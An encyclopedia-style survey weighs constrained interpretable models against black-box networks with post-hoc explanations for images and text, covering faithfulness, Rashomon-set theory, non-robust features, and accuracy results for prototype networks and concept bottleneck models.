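# Black-box models with faithful explanations versus interpretable models on images and text

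## The dispute and its terms

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the ability to explain a model in terms that a person can understand. Researchers who want it can restrict the model from the start so that a person can read how it arrives at an output, or they can train the most accurate model available, usually a deep neural network, and explain its outputs afterwards. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between the units until the outputs fit the examples. On tables of hospital or court records, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. On photographs and text, deep networks have been more accurate, and researchers still dispute how much accuracy they lose by restricting the model.

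### Columns, pixels and words

A table of hospital patients might have columns for age, sex and number of past strokes. Each column is meaningful by itself and means the same thing in every row. A doctor can check a rule such as "patients over 70 with at least one past stroke are at high risk" against what she knows, and object to it. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) contrast such tables with images, sound files and text, where a single pixel or word is of no use on its own.

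Image networks commonly take pictures 224 pixels wide and 224 high. At that size, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, a small brown bird, consists of 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. A rule such as "if the pixel in row 90, column 112 is brown, then sparrow" is useless, because that pixel may fall on the bird's throat in one picture and on a twig in the next. The features that identify the species, such as the markings on the head, exist only as patterns over many pixels, and the model has to construct them from the pixel values.

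Even words, which look more promising because each has a dictionary meaning, can count for or against a film depending on the words around them. In a review that reads "I kept waiting for it to get funny," the word "funny" counts against the film. A model that gives each word a fixed weight, as a simple model does for each column of a table, would probably score the sentence in the film's favour.

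Unstructured data are images, text and other raw inputs whose individual units carry little meaning out of context. For a table, people usually want a sparse model, one that uses only a few columns, because a person can hold only about seven things in mind at once. But as Rudin and colleagues suggest, nobody would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. For unstructured data, the designer has to make some intermediate step readable instead.

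### Readable models and opaque ones

A black-box model is a model whose computation is too complicated for a person to follow. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the usual starting point of this debate, argues against explaining such models and also applies the term to models that a company keeps secret. Its main example is COMPAS, a secret score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The documentation for COMPAS suggests that a person could understand the model if the company published it. A deep network with millions of connections would still be too complicated to follow if it were published, and this complexity is what matters for images and text.

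A constrained interpretable model is restricted in form so that a person can read at least part of how it reaches its output. Ordinary training searches for the model with the smallest error, while constrained training also penalises models that are hard to read or excludes some models altogether. For a list of if-then rules, Rudin minimises the share of misclassified training examples plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, removing one rule lowers this total as long as the error rises by less than one percentage point.

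A network that classifies photographs has no rules to count, so researchers usually build the constraint into its architecture. A prototype network classifies an image by how similar its parts are to stored parts of training images, for instance by comparing a bird's throat with a stored image of a sparrow's throat. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "striped head", and then computes the species from those concepts. A neural module network breaks a task into a sequence of named steps, such as "find" and "filter", and uses a separate small network for each. Attention, a mechanism common in text models, takes a weighted sum over internal representations of the words, and researchers long interpreted the weights as showing which words mattered.

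In most of these designs, the constraint covers only part of the model. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, point out that an attention weight applies to an internal representation, and that earlier layers may already have mixed several words into that representation. A reader can therefore see the weight but may be unable to tell what it applies to. Likewise, each step of a module network has a clear name, but the small network that performs the step is a black box, with little guarantee that it does what its name describes.

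A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. The table lists the main kinds and also includes the chain of thought, which is similar except that the model itself generates it.

| Kind of explanation | What it gives the reader |
|---|---|
| Attribution | A score for each pixel or word that states how much it contributed to the output. Drawn over a photograph, the scores form a saliency map. |
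| Rationale | A subset of the input, such as the words "waiting for it to get funny", offered as the reason for the output. |
| Surrogate model | A simpler model that imitates the black box's outputs. |
| Counterfactual | A minimal change to the input that would reverse the output: with $1,000 less debt, the applicant would have qualified for the loan. |
| Probe | A check on whether the network's internal activations carry some property, such as a word's part of speech. |
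| Circuit | A small part of the network that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. |
| Sparse autoencoder | A second network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. |

Attributions are the most common of these. One simple method scores each pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel changed very slightly. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, also estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction.

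### Faithful or merely convincing

All of these explanations can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the way the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible reason for it. If the reason is unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no reason, because she wrongly believes she knows how the model works.

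An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model, as an example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users will soon do better with the highlights than without them, because an odd-looking explanation is a good sign of an error. Yet the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Asking people whether an explanation looks right is not a good test either, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

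The same paper does not exempt constrained models. It argues that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that a model's makers must verify with the same tests that apply to post-hoc methods. Its cautionary example is attention, which researchers had called inherently interpretable before later studies cast doubt on whether its weights were faithful.

### The case for constrained models

Rudin first argues that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She finds that deep networks and large ensembles often do no better than logistic regression or short rule lists on structured data with meaningful features. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the models and using what they showed to correct the data brought significant improvements. She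 also argues on theoretical grounds that accurate interpretable models should exist in many fields, because many different models usually fit the same data about equally well.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond tables, and Rudin's own wording changed. The earlier workshop version, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), excluded image processing, speech and some language tasks from its claim that algorithms differ little. On vision, it said only that it "may be possible" to build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. The final version states that some forms of interpretability can be built into vision models without losing accuracy, and two years later Rudin and colleagues extended that claim to the most challenging vision benchmarks. But the one concrete result in the two early papers was stated more cautiously in the second.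 The workshop version described prototype networks as "as accurate as" the networks they came from, and the final version described them as "approximately as accurate". These changes don't refute her, but they do mean that her confidence about images rests on particular experiments with particular networks, and much less on the long experience with tables that supports the rest of her argument.

She also criticizes the explanations themselves, writing that "Explanations must be wrong." She argues that if an explanation matched the black box on every input, it would be an equivalent model that people could read, and nobody would need the black box. So a post-hoc explanation differs from the model on some inputs. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

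Even if an explanation matched all of a model's outputs, it could still misdescribe how the model produces them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a simple model that uses race can reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't. For photographs, the problem is that explanations are vague. A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered to the model, but not how the model used them to reach a label. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a picture of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

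She concludes from this that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule, which would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She acknowledges that constrained models need more expertise and harder computation, and that many organisations lack the staff. She allows that some application might need a black box, but says she has not met one in healthcare, criminal justice, energy or finance. Much of the data in those fields comes in tables.

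### The case for opaque models

One defence of the black box comes from medical ethics. Doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, whereas structural engineers know nearly all the causes that keep a bridge standing. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of how breast cancer recurs made it seem obviously right, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, doctors should base their trust in both treatments and models on careful testing, and preferring simpler but less accurate models leaves diseases undiagnosed.

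Defenders of black-box models say regulators should approve a model only for the specific task it has been shown to perform well, after tests on data from varied settings and a prospective trial against current care. They say hospitals should also keep checking the model afterwards. They warn, too, that an interpretable model can mislead. In one well-known dataset, patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Advocates of interpretable models cite this case because a person could see the strange association and correct it. Defenders of black-box models answer that the prediction was right for patients under standard care, and that the danger is mistaking a visible association for a cause.

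A similar argument from engineering is that black boxes are acceptable where errors do little harm, and useful where they reveal something new. For example, a network trained on retinal photographs could tell men from women, a difference nobody had noticed, and scientists then set out to learn why. The two sides hardly disagree about low-stakes uses. Rudin and colleagues also see little need for interpretability in advertising, or in outlining the chambers of the heart, where a person can check the result.

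The two sides are also closer on high-stakes decisions than their rhetoric suggests. Rudin's rule applies only where an interpretable model is equally accurate, while the medical argument objects to giving up accuracy. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists for the task at hand. Some of it is about how much accuracy matters. Other ethicists reply that a less accurate but more interpretable model may sometimes leave patients better off, so a higher test-set score isn't enough to decide which model to use.

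Validation can miss a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Rudin cites a chest X-ray network that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which marked the type of machine, not anything about the lungs. She writes that an interpretable model would have exposed this, and so would "even an explainable model". This is quite a concession from her, since it grants that a post-hoc explanation can sometimes expose a shortcut.

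### Training a network so that its explanation can be tested

Madsen and colleagues think both camps have a poor record. Post-hoc methods produce convincing pictures that fail under close examination, while constrained models perform worse than unconstrained ones, suit too few uses, or are less readable than claimed. They propose keeping the general-purpose network but training it differently.

Their clearest example starts with deleting the words that supposedly drove an output, to check whether the output changes. But a review with missing words is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change merely because the text is unusual. Training the network on texts with missing words addresses this problem. Researchers can then use the check to test explanations, and can even search for the explanation that scores best. This needs no special architecture,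 and researchers have done it with the standard language models RoBERTa and GPT-2.

A related approach trains the network to conform to an explanation that another model supplies. When the two train together, however, the explaining model can learn to encode the answer in its choice of words, which makes it a black box too. Language models that explain themselves in prose are another candidate, but in 2024 Madsen and colleagues found little evidence that such explanations were faithful, and they knew of no method to make them so.

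### Two conditions

Jacovi and Goldberg accept nearly the same premise as Rudin, that an explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and must fail on some inputs. But they conclude that, since perfect faithfulness is impossible, researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and decide when it is faithful enough. If they are right, the claim that a black box with an explanation can be the better choice depends on two conditions that experiments can test.

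The accuracy gap, which is the black-box model's accuracy minus the constrained model's on the same task, must be large enough to matter. A gap of one percentage point means a thousand more errors in 100,000 screening scans, but only a minor inconvenience on a website for birdwatchers. The measured gap is meaningful only if someone has seriously tried to build a good constrained model, which Rudin's reporting requirement would force. If the gap is zero and the stakes are high, the constrained model should be used under her rule.

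The explanation must also be faithful enough to answer the question someone is asking. If a hospital only wants to know whether its network relies on the word "portable", a saliency map that reliably highlights that word whenever the network uses it is enough, even if the map doesn't show how the network weighs the lung tissue. The same map may be useless to a patient who asks why the network found pneumonia. Constrained models must meet the same standard, because building prototypes or concepts into a network does not prove that they account for its outputs.

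## Theoretical arguments on whether interpretability costs accuracy

A chart from DARPA, the American military's research agency, suggests that models become less accurate as they become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. Mathematically, restricting the choice to interpretable models can never improve the best possible model, but it can improve the model that training finds.

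### The best possible model and the trained model

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on the models that training may choose from. They don't define the word. They assume only that someone has sorted the models into readable and unreadable ones without using the training data. Call the full class of models F and the readable ones G. A model's risk is the probability that it misclassifies a new example. Every model in G is also in F, so

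lowest risk in F ≤ lowest risk in G.

The inequality does not determine how large the difference is, and it may be zero. It also applies only when one class of models is a subset of the other. A prototype network has a layer that the original network lacks, so it is not strictly a restricted version of that network and could in principle be more accurate, though Dziugaite and colleagues do not discuss this case.

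In practice, nobody can simply pick the model with the lowest risk, because nobody can measure risk exactly. Training picks the model with the fewest errors on a finite sample, and the risk of that model has two parts:

risk of the trained model = approximation error + estimation error.

Approximation error is the lowest risk any model in the class can achieve, and more data does not reduce it. Estimation error is the extra risk that comes from fitting chance patterns in a finite sample. Restricting the class cannot lower approximation error, but it often lowers estimation error.

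Suppose the best possible deep network for some kind of scan has a risk of 4% and the best readable model 6%. With a few hundred scans, estimation error might add nine percentage points to the network's risk and three to the readable model's, so the readable model has the lower total risk, 9% compared with 13%. With a million scans, it might add only 0.5 and 0.2 points, giving the network the lower risk, 4.5% compared with 6.2%. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur. Once the training data far exceed the capacity of the larger class (roughly, the variety of labellings it can fit), estimation error is already small, so restricting the class can reduce it only slightly.

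On tasks where deep networks make very few errors, choosing from a smaller class of models may bring no advantage. For a class with capacity C and m training examples, the usual upper bound on the gap between training error and risk shrinks in proportion to √(C/m). If the class contains a model with almost no risk, the bound can shrink in proportion to C/m, which is much faster. With 100,000 examples, and ignoring constants, a class with capacity 1,000 that contains a near-perfect model has a bound of 1%. A restricted class with a tenth of that capacity, but without a near-perfect model, has a bound of about 3%.

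Restricting a model's form can also make a good model harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules that join three lists of conditions with "or", where each list joins its own conditions with "and". A person can read such a rule, but under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can reliably find an accurate one. An efficient algorithm does exist if it may instead write the rule as many three-way "or" conditions joined with "and". With 100 yes/no columns, there are eight million such conditions to choose from, so the formula may be too long to read. Failing to find an accurate readable model therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

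### Many good models

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Rudin argues on theoretical grounds that this set is often large enough to contain an interpretable model.

Researchers call it the Rashomon set, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title for datasets that many different models fit about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set for a class F and a margin θ:

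Rashomon set = every model f in F with error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ.

The error here is the training error. If the best model misclassifies 10% of the examples and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model that misclassifies at most 11%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

Rudin reasons that finite data is often not enough to identify one best model, so many models with different predictions may be nearly as good as the best. If this set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains some that simpler models approximate well. Those simpler models have nearly the same error, so they can belong to the set too. She qualifies the argument with "probably" and "if this theory holds".

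Semenova and colleagues give an example in which 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, and a "simple" class is formed by drawing models at random from all 100,000. If the simple class has 526 models, there is at least a 99% chance that a guarantee relating the best simple model's error to the best complex model's error holds. If only 0.1% of the complex models are good, the simple class needs 5,156 models. They call the random draw artificial because nobody chooses simple models that way.

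*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) uses two conditions to show that the Rashomon set, the set of models with close to the lowest error, can contain several simple models. A small change in a model must make only a small change in its error, and every complex model must have a simple one close to it. The paper pictures the result as balls packed into the Rashomon set. If every ball contains a simple model and four balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models.

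The Rashomon theorem assumes that every complex model has a simple, readable model close to it, and this assumption is hard to meet for images. A short list of rules can closely approximate many complicated models of a hospital table, but rules about single pixels will not closely approximate an image network. A prototype network might, but someone has to show that. The theorem therefore seems to assume nearly all of what is disputed about photographs, though the Rashomon papers do not draw this inference.

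Rudin suggests that when very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, this is a practical sign of a large Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues recommend checking for this by running several standard methods before starting the harder search for a readable model. Such similar performance is common on tabular data but, as Rudin accepts, not on pixels or sound files. Even so, a Rashomon set made up entirely of deep networks could include some with readable intermediate steps.

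### Noisy labels

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) later argued in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon sets are often large because of randomness in the labels. For example, two defendants may have identical records, but the police rearrest only one of them. No model can predict that difference from the records.

The argument starts from the variance of a model's errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases, and then 20% of the labels flip at random. Its measured error rises to 23%, and the variance of its errors rises from about 0.05 to 0.18. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new data. An analyst who checks models on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower decision trees. Good models make up a larger share of the models in that class, because the number of bad trees grows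 much faster with depth than the number of good ones. With so many good models, an even simpler one may be among them.

The evidence for these steps includes both proofs and experiments. Semenova and colleagues prove that variance rises with label noise and, under stated assumptions, that the Rashomon ratio is larger for shallower trees. They also computed the ratio for trees or linear models on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the models became more complex. When they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, which used tabular data with trees and linear models.

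What happens when the labels are clean? One of their theorems limits how much the members of a Rashomon set can disagree. Let e be the best model's training error plus θ. Then, for yes/no labels,

average disagreement ≤ 2e(1 − e) + 2θ,

where disagreement is the share of examples on which two members give different outputs, averaged over the distinct sets of outputs that members produce. With θ at 0.01, if the best model is wrong on 30% of the examples, the limit is about 45%. If the best model is wrong on only 1%, the limit is about 6%. A photograph task with clean labels and an accurate network resembles the latter case. The inference for such tasks, which the paper does not draw, is that noise gives little reason to expect a readable model among the accurate ones.

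An accurate interpretable model can exist even when the Rashomon set is small. Two models can classify every photograph the same way even if a person can understand only one of them. In the paper's experiments, the Rashomon sets for Car Evaluation and two of the Monks datasets contained fewer trees than those for noisier datasets, yet trees of depth four classified these cleaner datasets with low error.

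Image and text tasks also vary considerably in how noisy they are. An expert can usually name the bird in a clear photograph, but readers may disagree about whether an ironic film review is favourable. If a scan is labelled by whether the patient will have cancer within two years, the label is about as random as one in a hospital table. So the noise argument should be stronger for forecasts made from images than for naming what is in them. Even then, it supports simpler models, which need not be readable. An analyst with noisy scans might train a smaller network that a person still could not follow.

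### Features that predict well but have no name

Rudin argues that if a hidden pattern helps a black box predict, an interpretable model might find and use it too. This is her reply to people who value black boxes for finding such patterns. Her argument holds only if people can make sense of the pattern, and experiments on adversarial examples suggest that sometimes they can't.

An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a network to give the wrong label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes work because networks rely on features that do predict the label. They define a feature as any number computed from the image, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after an adversary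 makes the worst permitted small change to each image. People can't recognise the features that are useful but not robust.

To show that these features exist, the researchers built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For example, they could change the pixels in a picture of a dog very slightly, until an ordinary network labeled it a cat, and then store it with the label "cat". A person would still see a dog. They changed the whole training set this way, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, every class had a fixed substitute, so that all dogs became cats, and a network that learned from the visible dog would get the test photographs wrong.

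| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give about 10% accuracy. Networks trained only on apparently mislabeled images did far better than that on both collections. Ilyas and colleagues note Gabriel Goh's finding that some visible information leaks into the random version, but this leak accounts for little of the accuracy. In the fixed version, relying on visible information would lower the network's accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that not all adversarial examples arise this way, since Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit such features.

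"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that nobody can expect explanations to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as models rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that people can't recognize. This is a problem for post-hoc methods, because a saliency map adjusted to look sensible may hide what the network actually used. Constrained models have a different problem. A model that uses only what people can name has to do without these features, and it may lose accuracy as a result.

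The table shows how accurate a model can be using only the unnamed features. It doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose without them, which depends on how well the remaining features can replace them. In the theoretical part of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues describe one setting where robust training lowers accuracy and a similar one where a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

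These features may not always be beyond human understanding. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may lack the visual acuity to see them, or may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread over a whole image. But it also describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. Medical images raise the same problem, since networks can detect signals in them that experts cannot see.

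### A worked example with four species

Suppose a collection of photographs contains four equally common bird species, A, B, C and D. A concept bottleneck model receives only one yes/no concept, "striped head", which is true of A and B and false of C and D. If the answer is yes, the model can do no better than guess between A and B. Its highest possible accuracy is

½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 50%.

More photographs will not improve accuracy, because the limit is approximation error. A black box that uses the whole picture might reach 100%, so the gap would be 50 points.

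Adding a second concept, "dark throat", which is true of A and C, gives each of the four species a different pair of answers and raises the limit to 100%. The second concept has to be independent of the first, because if it were also true of A and B only, the limit would stay at 50%. In general, k yes/no concepts produce at most 2^k combinations of answers, so seven concepts can separate at most 128 of 200 equally common species, limiting accuracy to 64%. Eight concepts could be enough for all 200.

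In this example, the loss comes from an incomplete list of concepts, and adding one more good concept removes it. The loss would remain if A and B differed only in a pattern that nobody could name. The calculation also assumes that the model passes on each concept as a strict yes or no. Many models instead pass on a score such as 0.73, which can carry extra information about the species, an effect called concept leakage.

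### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin argues that a perfect explanation would make the black box redundant, which assumes that an explanation is a readable copy of the whole model. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) formalizes this idea. It defines a model's explanation error at complexity k as the smallest error that any copy of complexity k or less can achieve. If k is low enough for a person to read the copy, and the model is too complex to be reproduced exactly at that level, some error must remain.

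Noise weakens the case for post-hoc explanations in one respect. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) contrasts learning from noisy labels, where a simple model can often do as well as a complex one, with approximating a model that has already been chosen, where a simpler model is generally less accurate. The approximation has to reproduce the chosen model's outputs, including its errors. Two models that are each right on 80% of the same yes/no cases can disagree on as many as 40% of them. An interpretable model might therefore match the black box's accuracy and still describe it poorly. Where such a model exists, this favours using it instead of the black box.

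The reply is that most people who ask for an explanation do not want a copy of the model, and that an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. Rudin's own paper contains a good example. She imagines a lender whose model refuses a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". An applicant who meets that condition can be given it as the reason for her refusal. The reason is short and exactly true of the model, though it reveals almost nothing about the rest of it.

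The explanation correctly gave a sufficient reason for refusing her, but she may have wanted to know what she would have to change. If she also meets another condition for refusal, such as having at least four bad past trades, she would still be refused after clearing her delinquencies.

The same reply can apply to a deep network. To find out whether a hospital's network would still predict pneumonia if the word "portable" were missing from an X-ray, a researcher can cover the word and run the network again, without describing millions of connections. But the loan model's reasons are easy to extract and certain to be correct because it is made of separate conditions. A network has no such list, and an image with a patch over it may be an out-of-distribution input. Theorems also limit what researchers can reliably infer from some attribution methods. Rudin would prefer to call many such explanations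 "trends" or "summary statistics" of a model's predictions, and she seems right about those that only describe patterns in the outputs.

Requiring a faithful explanation may itself reduce accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues give, as one example of a restricted class, all the models that a readable surrogate approximates well. This restriction excludes networks that fail the requirement, so the best remaining network cannot have lower risk than the best network overall. A hospital that requires an explanation to pass a test should compare the interpretable model with the networks that pass, which may not include the most accurate one.

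## Accuracy comparisons on images

Theory does not determine the size of the accuracy gap, so researchers measure it, usually by adding a constraint to an existing network, called the backbone, and comparing the two versions. The backbone turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and the constrained part of the model computes the label from them.

### Prototype networks

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a prototype network that many later designs extend. Its convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, reduce a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells and represent each cell as a list of between 128 and 512 numbers. A prototype is one such list, copied from a single cell of a training photograph, such as a cell that covers a sparrow's head.

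To classify a new photograph, ProtoPNet computes the squared distance d² between a prototype and each of the 49 cells. It then converts each distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly that part appears anywhere in the picture. For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the head prototype of that species scores 3.954, and the head prototype of Brewer's sparrow scores 1.447.

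The last step is a weighted sum. With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, there are 2,000 similarity scores, and each species has its own weight for every one of them. Training starts with a weight of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. If the two head prototypes were the only ones, these starting weights would give

clay-colored sparrow: 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23
Brewer's sparrow: 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53

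and the network would choose the clay-colored sparrow.

Training first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, so that each photograph has a cell close to a prototype of its own species and no cell close to the prototypes of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so a person can see the part of the photograph it came from. Finally, it adjusts the weights in the sum. A person can follow the arithmetic after the grid, but the convolutional layers that produce the grid are as opaque as those in any other network.

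### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes models of the form f(g(x)), where a network g computes concept scores from the image x and a function f computes the label from those scores alone. For birds, the concepts are 112 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. For this task f is a single layer of weights, so a reader can see how much each attribute adds to each species' score.

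Training the two parts together means minimising two losses at once:

total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss.

Suppose network A has a label loss of 0.50 and a concept loss of 2, while network B has a label loss of 0.40 and a concept loss of 6. If λ, the weight on the concept loss, is 1, A has the lower total loss, 2.5 against 6.4. If λ is 0.01, B has the lower total, 0.46 against 0.52, although its concept predictions are much less accurate. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for birds and λ = 1 for knee X-rays. They also tried training g on the concepts first and f afterwards, which prevents the label loss from altering the concepts.

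The bottleneck also lets a person correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur score, and the model recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that accuracy rose well above that of the standard network, which has no concept scores to correct.

### B-cos networks

In ProtoPNet and in concept bottlenecks, the constraint applies near the end of the network. A B-cos network changes every layer instead. An ordinary unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and usually replaces negative results with zero. A B-cos unit has no added constant and computes

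output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w · x),

where w is a list of weights with length 1, w · x is the weighted sum, and cos(x, w) measures how well the pattern of the input matches the pattern of the weights. Take an input of length 10 and B = 2. If the cosine is 0.9, the weighted sum is 9 and the unit's output is 8.1. If the cosine is 0.1, the weighted sum is 1 and the output only 0.1. Poor matches therefore count for very little, and training favours weights that resemble patterns in the images.

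For any one image, all the cosines are fixed numbers, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, a table of weights. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix for the whole network:

output = W(x) · x.

Each pixel's contribution to a class score is its value times its weight in W(x), and the contributions add up exactly to the score. An ordinary network can often be rewritten in a similar way, but constants are left over and the weights tend to look like noise.

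However, the matrix W(x) is different for every image. It explains one score exactly, but it doesn't give a rule that covers all photographs. It also doesn't show what the score would be if some pixels changed, because the weights would change too. None of the 2026 comparisons below includes a B-cos network, so they don't show how much this constraint reduces accuracy.

### The first measurements

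Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds and cars was comparable to that of the same network without prototypes. Several ProtoPNets combined performed about as well as some of the best deep models of the time. The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Chen and colleagues cropped each one to a box that someone had drawn around the bird, which removed much of the background. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) lists ProtoPNet at 84.8% on cropped photographs and 81.1% on full ones, so a user without such boxes should expect the lower figure.

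Later prototype networks were more accurate. Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes consist of parts that can shift position, reached 86.4% accuracy on full bird photographs, about the same as the 86.5% reached by MA-CNN, a network that learns to focus on parts of the bird. On dog photographs, it reached 86.5%, compared with 77.3% for the original ProtoPNet.

These figures may be somewhat too high. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) points out that the released code for ProtoPNet and its extensions uses no validation set (images held back for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training). If researchers make those choices based on test accuracy, that accuracy overstates how well the model will do on new photographs. The accuracy gap between the interpretable model and the black box would be less affected if researchers made those choices the same way for both.

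Koh and colleagues found that on birds, the bottleneck trained with both losses together was right 80.1% of the time and the standard network 82.5%, a gap of 2.4 points. Training the bottleneck's two parts separately widened the gap to between six and seven points. But the standard network had learned only from species labels, while the bottleneck had also learned from the attributes. When they trained an unrestricted network to predict the attributes as an extra output, it reached 83.8%, 3.7 points above the jointly trained bottleneck. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck had a slightly lower error than either opaque network.

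The bird attributes were also unusually convenient. Because the original labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow got that label. The attributes therefore nearly identify the species, which probably helps a bottleneck more than attributes that vary between photographs would.

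Label-free concept bottlenecks avoid the expense of labelling attributes by hand. A language model lists concepts for each class name, and a vision-language model such as CLIP, trained on pictures with captions, scores how well each concept matches a picture. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) quotes accuracies from the original papers on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of object. The label-free method reached 71.95%, and LaBo, another bottleneck with concepts from a language model, reached 83.97%. These figures show that bottlenecks work at this scale and that two of them can differ by 12 points, but no black-box accuracy is given alongside them, so they don't measure the gap between bottlenecks and black-box models.

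### Results from 2026

Tapli and colleagues try to narrow the gap by distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Their teacher is a linear probe, a single layer of weights trained directly on the backbone's features. It counts as a black box here because the features have no names. The label of a photograph might be just "husky", while the teacher's output might be 70% husky, 25% malamute and 5% wolf, which carries information about which animals look alike. The bottleneck's final layer minimises

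α × (error on the true labels + penalty on the weights) + β × (difference from the teacher's output).

Distillation changes only the weights from concepts to labels, not the concept scores. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised the bottleneck's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, while the teacher scored 91.3%. On Places365, a scene dataset, it raised the bottleneck's accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, while the teacher scored 47.3%. Distillation closed about a third of the gap to the teacher on ImageNet100 and about an eighth on Places365.

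*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) replaces the single list of concepts with a decision tree. The tree might first separate animals from vehicles, then domestic animals from wild ones, and each split uses its own small set of concepts. On CIFAR-10, a prediction used about seven concepts on average instead of 57, with no loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary bottleneck.

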